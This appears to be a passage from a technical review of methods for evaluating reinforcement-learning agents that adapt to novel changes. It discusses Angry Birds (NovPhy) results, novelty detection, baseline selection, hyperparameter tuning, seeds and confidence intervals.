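| Naive Adapt | 16% | 21% |

The adaptive agents did much better than the online ones with both networks. The online DQN overtook its frozen copy within the first 20 tasks but then barely improved, so it was not on course to catch up with the adaptive agents soon after the trial ended. People passed about the same share of their first two tasks as the adaptive agents did of their first 20, and were well ahead after that.

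Naive Adapt's mean of 0.18 is almost the same as the online DQN's 0.19, a poor result for a trained network that kept learning. But the two agents succeeded on different changes. Naive Adapt did three times as well as the online DQN when the air current reversed, perhaps because one new combination of target, trajectory and delay worked on many of those levels. In the storm, it scored zero and the online DQN scored 0.21. Gamage and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps only one solution at a time will struggle when different levels need different solutions.

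The storm is the one change where the frozen networks did best. They scored 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.20 or 0.21 for the online and adaptive versions. The reported errors are around 0.1, so the difference may not be real. However, by the same calculation, the online DQN fell from about 27 per cent in the first half to 21 per cent in the second, while the frozen DQN stayed at 27. The online Relational agent fell from 24 to 20 per cent, while its frozen version stayed at 29. Updates that damaged a partly successful policy would produce this pattern.

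NAPPING may not have helped in the storm because of how it judges actions. In the rolling version, the player has to use the first bird only to start the storm, then hit a round block with the second so that the storm carries the block to the pig. In the other Angry Birds tests that Xue describes, NAPPING counts a shot as a failure if it destroys no pig. If NovPhy's adaptive agents used the same rule, they would have rejected the necessary first shot.

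The same explanation would fit the results by scenario. The adaptive agents' AP was between 0.55 and 0.60 for rolling, falling and sliding, and about 0.37 for hitting a target with one force. For targets that need several hits, it was only 0.11 with DQN and 0.16 with Relational, while the online DQN scored 0.15 and Naive Adapt 0.17. A first hit that weakens a pig without destroying it would also look like a failure. Gamage and colleagues don't explain either result. Checking a log of the rejected shots would settle the question.

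Datalab doesn't learn, so its pass rate should stay level after the change. But with the magnetic blocks, its pass rate, inferred from its scores, fell from 26 per cent over the first 20 novel tasks to 10 per cent over the last 20. Each figure covers 4,000 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the drop seems to come from the levels that need several hits. Later tasks on those levels may have been harder for Datalab, or something in its software may have carried over from one task to the next. Either way, not every slope in these curves reflects learning.

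### Detection

Only people, the three heuristic agents and the random agent had to report the change. The agents' detectors monitored their own pass rates. The averages over the eight changes were:

| Player | Trials correctly detected (CDT) | Detection delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Datalab | 0.45 | 7.7 |
| Eagle's Wing | 0.45 | 9.5 |
| Pig Shooter | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| Random | 0.28 | 15.2 |

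People usually reported the change on the first novel task. They took slightly longer with the changes to the air current and the magnetic blocks, which look the same as before until something touches them. They detected the stronger air current in the single-force levels least often. Pinto, Xue and colleagues argue that evaluators need to know how hard a change is to detect before judging how well an agent detects it, and propose a way to measure that difficulty for physical changes.

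Datalab and Eagle's Wing did only slightly better on CDT than the 0.40 that a well-chosen random alarm could reach in these trials, although they were considerably faster. Pig Shooter had the shortest delay and the worst CDT. It fires at pigs regardless of what else is on the level, so its result tends to be the same from one task to the next, and a change is hard to detect from its pass rate.

The random agent's 0.28 is not a pure guessing rate. Its detector compared the pass rates in two consecutive windows of five tasks and used a threshold of 0.2, so a lucky pass or two could trigger it. The agent's CDT was highest (0.55) with the magnetic blocks, where it passed the most tasks, and lowest (0.01) with the moved slingshot, where it passed none, which suggests that lucky passes triggered the detector.

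People sometimes did worse when they missed a change. When the air current reversed in the rolling levels, those who didn't notice did significantly worse, because the shot had to change considerably. In five of the 40 combinations, people who took longer to report the change also did worse at the end, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7. These correlations don't show that early detection improved results, since a less skilful player might be slow both to notice a change and to deal with it.

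An earlier competition gives a further reason to keep the two abilities apart. In 2021, six teams entered Angry Birds agents in a contest with six secret changes and ten trials for each. Xue reports the following results:

| Agent | Trials correctly detected | Delay in games | Points in novel games (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 |
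| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND won the detection prize, which was based on both detection rate and delay, but came fifth on points. BamBirds scored more than OpenMIND even though it almost never detected a change correctly. Points measure general skill at the game as well as adaptation, so BamBirds may have been the stronger player before anything changed.

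### How evenly the test treated the players

Gamage and colleagues told only the seven learning agents (the six networks and Naive Adapt) when the change occurred. Comparisons among the six networks are fair in this respect, but the networks' lead over the heuristic agents might shrink if the networks had to detect the change themselves. No artificial agent in the study both detected a change and adapted to it.

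The two groups also differed in training, because the networks practised on the normal tasks of each combination before facing its novel tasks, while the heuristic agents relied on general rules without such practice. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore have existed before the change, and AP doesn't subtract it. This is less of a concern when comparing the frozen, online and adaptive versions of the same network, which started with the same training.

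The detection scores for the artificial agents are probably too high. Gamage and colleagues tried 12 combinations of method, window length and threshold, and reported each agent's results with whichever gave the highest CDT. With 1,600 trials per agent, luck in this selection would raise the scores only slightly. The more serious problem is that they chose the settings using the same changes the agents were supposed to find unexpected, so those settings might do worse on other changes.

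For all three heuristic agents, the best setting compared the pass rate over the last ten tasks with the agent's normal pass rate and raised an alarm when they differed by 1.5 standard deviations. Heuristic agents aren't trained, so someone has to supply their normal pass rate. The threshold is also low enough that it would cause many false alarms in a long normal phase. If an agent passes half of its normal tasks, about 11 per cent of ten-task windows will cross the threshold by chance.

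With the magnetic blocks, the adaptive agents scored 0.75 and 0.72, ahead of people at 0.69, but the agents' scores come from their 21st to 40th novel tasks and the people's from their third and fourth. People were still improving. Over all eight changes, they passed about 65 per cent of their first two novel tasks and 84 per cent of the last two, so AP probably understates what they could have reached with more practice.

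Other differences favoured people. An agent returns to its original state after every trial, but a person who has played nine trials with a change in each will expect one in the tenth. People were also asked after every task whether they had noticed a novelty, which gave them a reason to look for one. Short trials make guessing slightly harder, if anything. If each length of normal phase was equally likely, a random alarm could reach a CDT of only about 0.35 in the people's trials, so guessing can't explain their 0.96.

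### Later tests

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer kind of agent on Angry Birds. It gave 34 levels to 17 vision–language models, which chose the angle and power of each shot. The best model passed 41 per cent of the levels, compared with 65 per cent for a human player and 18 per cent for random shots. The study did not change the rules partway through a series of levels, so it measured skill at the game rather than recovery from a novelty. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The terminal tasks that Singh and colleagues built in 2026 include unannounced changes, but only language-model agents attempted them.

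The closest follow-up is Xue's test of NAPPING on the changes from the 2022 competition. The test also included Datalab and Naive Adapt, but no online network. Naive Adapt solved some of the changed levels after a single attempt. One change described every object by a circle instead of its true outline. Naive Adapt crashed on it because its code required a list of corners, so a pass rate of zero there reflects a software fault as much as a failure to adapt.

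In the same test, the NAPPING agents recovered when the slingshot became twice as tall, although this change also required different release points. They could aim up to 35 pixels above or below a target, which was probably enough to correct the planner's error. In NovPhy, the slingshot had moved to the far side of the level, and a small correction to the aim could not have reversed the direction of the shot.

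## Choosing the baseline agents

A baseline agent is a reference agent that an evaluator runs under the same conditions as the tested agent to rule out other explanations for the results. For example, the test with the taller slingshot did not include a copy of the NAPPING agents' networks that simply continued training, so further training of any kind might have worked just as well.

### Starting from the claim

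The evaluator can work backwards from the claim to the baselines:

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the component, the kinds of change and the score. For example: "The repair component raises the pass rate over the last 20 of 40 novel tasks when objects start to behave differently."
2. List other ways in which the tested agent could have reached the same score.
3. For each one, find an agent that could succeed in that way without the component.
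4. Before running the trials, write down which results would count against the claim.

Suppose an adaptive agent passes 60 per cent of the final novel tasks. The table gives invented pass rates for eight baselines, along with the adaptive agent's ANRP against each, which is its final performance divided by the sum of its own and the baseline's:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Baseline's pass rate | Adaptive agent's ANRP |
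|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Is the task trivial? | 2% | 0.97 |
| Heuristic agent | Is learning necessary? | 35% | 0.63 |
| Same network, frozen | Did updating help? | 20% | 0.75 |
| Same network, online | Did the new component help? | 30% | 0.67 |
| Simple searcher with memory | Is it only trial and error? | 60% | 0.50 |
| New network with the same amount of practice | Did old knowledge help? | 5% | 0.92 |
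| Network trained on the changed task until it stops improving | What is attainable? | 80% | 0.43 |
| People | Can a player work out the change in time? | 90% | 0.40 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, but its ANRP ranges from 0.40 to 0.97. Against the frozen copy, it scores 60/(20 + 60) = 0.75, which looks like successful adaptation. Against the searcher, it scores 60/(60 + 60) = 0.50, so it does no better than an agent that tries things and remembers what worked. These results would support the claim that updating helped, but not that the component does anything more sophisticated than trial and error.

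Averaging several baselines can make an agent look better than it is. Pinto and colleagues used the mean performance of three competition agents because no agent is clearly the best at Angry Birds. If three baselines scored 10, 20 and 60, their mean would be 30, and an agent that scored 60 would get an ANRP of 0.67 even though it only matched the best baseline. Reporting ANRP against each baseline separately avoids this.

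The frozen copy and the fully trained network also give a useful scale. If $F$ and $C$ are their scores and $A$ is the tested agent's, the share of the possible recovery is

$$R = \frac{A - F}{C - F}$$

In the example, $R$ is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or two thirds. When $C$ is close to $F$, the change left little to recover, so $R$ is meaningless.

### Building each baseline

The random agent needs the same set of actions as the others. Its score can be well above zero. In one of the test games in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), random movement catches 20% of the falling objects, so a catch rate of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

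A heuristic baseline should use whatever knowledge the developers gave the tested agent. If they wrote a rule for judging each action, as NAPPING's developers did, the heuristic agent should use that rule directly to choose its actions.

The code-completion system Cursor Tab shows why such a baseline matters. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use it as one example in arguing that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Its developers retrain it on users' responses about every two hours. It showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 per cent. If that rise is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. A fixed rule that hid the least promising suggestions might have had much the same effect. Users still benefit from fewer interruptions, but the figures don't show that continued learning was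 necessary.

The frozen copy should have exactly the weights that the tested agent had when the environment changed. But a policy that nobody updates may be too weak a baseline for a claim about real use. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that many operators already retrain their systems when performance falls below some limit. An evaluator could add an agent retrained in this way and count the cost and delay of retraining.

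The online copy should start from the same weights at the same moment and receive any extra feedback that the new component gets. If the component has several parts, the evaluator can also remove them one at a time to find any that contribute little. In SAIL-ON, for example, several teams built agents that could identify the kind of change that had occurred, but Holder and colleagues report that this ability did not significantly improve adaptation.

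Naive Adapt is a simple searcher with memory, but it begins with a rule for shooting at pigs, so it differs from the NAPPING agents even before the change. A closer match would keep the frozen network, try random alternatives when its action fails, and reuse the last alternative that worked. Comparing NAPPING with this searcher would show how much NAPPING gains from dividing situations into regions.

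A new network should get only as much practice on the changed task as the tested agent. It would learn almost nothing in a trial with 40 novel tasks, so this baseline is mainly useful in longer tests. For example, Balloch and colleagues' trained agent needed 300,000 steps in the grid with swapped keys. Training a new PPO agent there for the same number of steps would show whether the old training had saved time or left habits that slowed the agent down.

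The evaluator trains a network on the changed task until it stops improving to find out what performance is attainable. In MountainCar, Xue and colleagues instead used a strong PPO agent that generalized well, which required less computation, and called its results the "empirical maximum performance". Those results show what one good policy could do, but a network trained on each changed task might have done better. Training a separate network for each of 2,000 changed versions would be impractical, but doing so for 20 randomly chosen versions would give a reasonable estimate.

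Human players can show that it is possible to discover the change and adapt to it within the trial. They don't set an upper limit on performance. Their success also reveals little about how much a machine should need to learn, because people have a lifetime of experience with moving objects, doors and keys.

Every agent should also run in trials where nothing changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, compares ordinary reinforcement learning with evolutionary methods, which alter networks at random and keep the better ones, while the task keeps switching. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, reinforcement learning earned higher returns than the evolutionary methods. It also earned higher returns when the task never switched, so its lead was not evidence of better adaptation.

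### Giving every agent the same chance

All agents should receive the same notice that a change has occurred, or none at all. They should also receive the same kind of input, because a change that affects one kind may not affect another. When every object in Angry Birds took on the pigs' colour, Xue and colleagues' NAPPING agents were unaffected because they read object labels instead of colours. Similarly, Goel and colleagues note that a flipped room is new to an agent that relies on a fixed layout but may not be new to one that senses distances to objects. If the inputs have to differ, the evaluator should say which changes each agent could observe.

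The agents need equal interaction with the changed environment, measured in steps or tasks. They may still train unequally, because one agent may update its network many more times per step than another. In the neuroevolution comparison, making only an eighth of the updates helped in two simple environments where PPO tends to lose plasticity, but an eighth was too few to learn a task on HalfCheetah. The evaluator should therefore report updates and computing time as well as steps.

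If the agents share a tool, such as the trajectory planner in NovPhy, the evaluator should treat it as part of every agent that uses it. A score of zero then reflects the agent and planner together, and a few trials with a corrected planner would show which of them failed.

The agents should also perform about equally well before the change. Goel and colleagues trained their PPO agents until these did about as well as the planner, and all the agents passed every normal task. Xue and colleagues' weaker PPO agent failed the normal MountainCar task, with the worst possible average reward of −500, yet solved some of the changed versions. NAPPING improved this agent, but the agent had no earlier success to recover, so the gain is evidence of improved skill more than of adaptation. When one agent is much stronger than another, the evaluator can use an earlier training checkpoint of the stronger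 agent or report both agents' normal pass rates beside the results.

On a live system, two agents can't always face the same conditions. To test a matching algorithm that keeps learning, Lyft, a ride-hailing company, switched back and forth between it and the old policy. Behdin and colleagues recommend such "switchback" experiments. The weakness of these experiments is that one policy can affect the other's results, since a match made under one determines where a driver is when the other takes over.

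### Tuning without seeing the changes

Developers choose many settings before training, including the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the size of the replay memory. DQN has more than 14 of these hyperparameters, and they can affect the result as much as the choice of algorithm.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize the usual way of choosing an agent's settings in continual reinforcement learning. Developers try each combination over the agent's whole lifetime and report the best one, so they select settings that suit changes the agent has yet to meet. In their tests, this "lifetime tuning" hid differences between algorithms. All the algorithms succeeded equally under it, but those designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning could use only a fraction of the lifetime.

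Their 2024 paper describes the alternative. Developers of an agent that will run for $n$ steps may test each combination for only the first $\lfloor 0.01kn \rfloor$ steps. They then fix the best combination and run the agent from the start for all $n$ steps. With $k = 1$ and a lifetime of 10 million steps, they can test each combination for 100,000 steps.

One of the 2024 experiments closely resembles a novelty trial. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned the soft actor-critic learning algorithm on 1 per cent of the experiment, all of it walking. The agent learned to walk faster than one with the standard settings, but its performance dropped at the switch and it then learned almost nothing about running.

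Short tuning seems to favour settings that give quick early progress. In the falling-objects game, DQN's learning rate was 0.001 after short tuning and 0.0001 after lifetime tuning. On a version of CartPole, the share of random actions was 1 per cent after short tuning and 10 per cent after lifetime tuning.

In the earlier example with two keys, an agent that chose at random on only 1 per cent of tasks would probably not try the blue key within 40 tasks. An evaluator who tunes the online baseline only on normal tasks may therefore turn off the exploration that the baseline needs in a novelty test, which would make the new component look better than it is.

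A reasonable compromise is to tune every agent on practice changes and test it on different ones. For example, developers could tune the agents on fences and new tools, then test them on swapped keys and safe lava. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2025) did something similar with classifiers that learn new categories in stages, choosing settings on one dataset and evaluating them on another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading algorithms failed to match their published performance. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule, tuning only on the first task so that no information about later ones affects the settings. Neither study involves reinforcement learning, but information about the test can affect an agent's settings there in the same way.

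Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that tuning should be part of deployment, with methods that adjust their own settings as they learn. (Golnaz Mesbahi co-wrote this paper and the 2024 and 2025 ones, so the three are not independent.) Evaluators don't have to wait for such methods to mature. If operators know which changes are likely, it is sensible to tune for them, but the evaluation then tests how agents handle expected change.

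To equalise tuning effort, it is fairer to let each agent's developers try the same number of combinations of settings, with the same number of runs for each, than to give every agent the same settings. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) used the same settings throughout and found that the ranking of continual-learning methods changed with the number of network layers that could learn. It acknowledges that the settings may have suited some conditions better than others, which could explain part of the change. Choosing a detection threshold or writing a scoring rule for a particular game is also tuning and should count towards the limit.

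### Seeds, trials and changes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Two networks trained in the same way from different seeds can behave quite differently after the environment changes, even if both complete every normal task.

In CartPole, Xue and colleagues ran all their DQN trials with one pretrained network and all their PPO trials with another. The results are precise for those two networks, but even more trials with them wouldn't show how much a DQN trained from a different seed would gain from NAPPING.

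The same reasoning applies to changes. If $S$ trained networks each face $C$ changes in $T$ trials per change, the standard error of the average difference between two agents is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{CST}}$$

where $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations of the difference between changes, networks and single trials. (The formula ignores the possibility that particular networks suit particular changes.) With invented values of 20, 8 and 30 percentage points, it gives:

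| Changes | Networks | Trials for each pair | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 40 | 320 | 10.8 points |
| 8 | 1 | 400 | 3,200 | 10.7 points |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 320 | 7.7 points |
| 32 | 10 | 1 | 320 | 4.7 points |

Running ten times as many trials barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 320 trials over more networks and changes cuts it by more than half. The changes also have to differ from one another, because 32 values of gravity would provide much less evidence than 32 kinds of change.

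In Gamage and colleagues' results for DQN, the adaptive version's final pass rate was about 25 percentage points higher than the online version's, averaged over the eight changes in NovPhy. Treating the eight differences as a sample gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 44 points. The online version led the frozen one by 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 10. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that NAPPING would help this network with other changes of the same general kind, but not that ordinary online learning would.

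If an evaluator treated the 1,600 trials per agent as independent, the first interval would extend at most 3.5 points either side of the average. That narrower interval is appropriate for claims about these eight changes, but not about novelty in general. Even the wider interval is approximate, because it is based on only eight values and the designers chose the changes to represent different categories, not at random.

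For seeds, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5 per cent significance level:

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{s_d}{d}\right)^2 + 2$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two agents that share a starting network. If $s_d$ is 10 points, ten seeds are enough to detect a 10-point difference, but detecting a 5-point difference takes 34. A pilot run with a few seeds gives a rough value for $s_d$. Mesbahi and colleagues used similar numbers of seeds, with ten for most experiments and 30 to measure the effect of $k$.

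The number of trials matters most for yes-or-no results, such as whether the agent detected the change correctly. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 380 trials.

### Reporting intervals

A plus-or-minus figure is useful only if the evaluator says what it measures. Goel and colleagues report standard deviations over ten seeds. With ten seeds, a standard deviation of 100 corresponds to a standard error of 32 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 either side of the mean, so readers who mistake one of these measures for another will badly misjudge the result.

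The interval should be for the difference between two agents. For example, when the trader worked only at a distance, Goel and colleagues' PPO agent took an average of 350,880 steps to adapt (standard deviation 237,039). With an added reward for curiosity, the average was 227,040 steps (standard deviation 112,120), about a third fewer. But the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about −56,000 to 303,000 steps, so the curiosity reward may not have helped.

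When agents share starting networks and tasks, the evaluator should subtract their results pair by pair before calculating the confidence interval, to remove variation that affects both. Bootstrapping is a good alternative when the results are far from a normal distribution. It draws many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies. To support a general claim, each sample should draw whole changes first, then networks, then trials. Drawing only trials would treat thousands of attempts at eight changes as thousands of independent results.

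The evaluator should report how many runs never recovered and the median recovery time over all runs, recording the median as "not reached" if more than half did not recover.

### The case against a large suite

A full set of baselines can take more compute than developing the agent. Training a network to convergence for each of 32 changes and ten seeds takes 320 runs, or 1.28 billion steps if each run needs the 4 million that Goel and colleagues used. Tuning adds to this. Mesbahi and colleagues list hyperparameter values for DQN that allow 960 combinations. Testing all of them on ten seeds would take 960 million steps if each test ran for 1 per cent of the agent's lifetime, and 96 billion if it ran for the whole lifetime. Few university groups have the compute to do this for every baseline, so strict requirements might leave such comparisons to large companies.

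A larger suite of baselines also gives researchers more chances to pick a flattering result. Eight baselines and five scores make 40 comparisons. If none of the differences were real, about two would still be significant at the 5 per cent level, and researchers could mention only those in the abstract.

These objections justify leaving out baselines that don't bear on the claim, but not the one most likely to undermine it. The frozen copy and the random agent need no training, and a searcher can be written in a few dozen lines of code. The evaluator can also easily guard against selective reporting by naming the main comparison before running the trials and publishing every result.

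### A minimal suite and a full one

For a new adaptive component, the minimal suite would be:

- the same network, frozen
- the same network, online, with the same information about the change
- a simple searcher with memory that starts from the frozen network
- a random agent

Every agent should also run in some trials without a change. About ten training seeds are a sensible starting point, and any remaining budget is better spent on testing more changes than on repeating trials. If the tested agent contains hand-written knowledge and there is room for only four agents, a heuristic agent that uses the same knowledge should replace the random one.

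The full suite adds:

- a heuristic agent
- a new network with the same amount of practice on the changed task
- a network trained on the changed task until it stops improving
- an agent whose operators retrain it when performance drops
- versions of the tested agent with one part removed
- people, if they can use the same controls

Language-model agents need different versions of these baselines. The same model without saved notes takes the place of the frozen copy, and a script that tries standard alternatives in a fixed order can serve as the searcher. Telling the model exactly what changed, as Singh and colleagues did, gives a practical estimate of how well it could do if it diagnosed the change perfectly.

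### Judging a published comparison

1. What is the claim, and which baseline could have refuted it?
2. Do the frozen, online and adaptive versions start from the same trained networks?
3. Did all the agents get the same information about the change and the same feedback on their actions?
4. How well did each agent perform before the change?
5. How many settings did the developers try for each agent, and had they seen the test changes?
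6. Could a shared tool have made success impossible?
7. How many networks and different changes does the interval cover?
8. Do the results include every agent, every change and every run that failed to recover?
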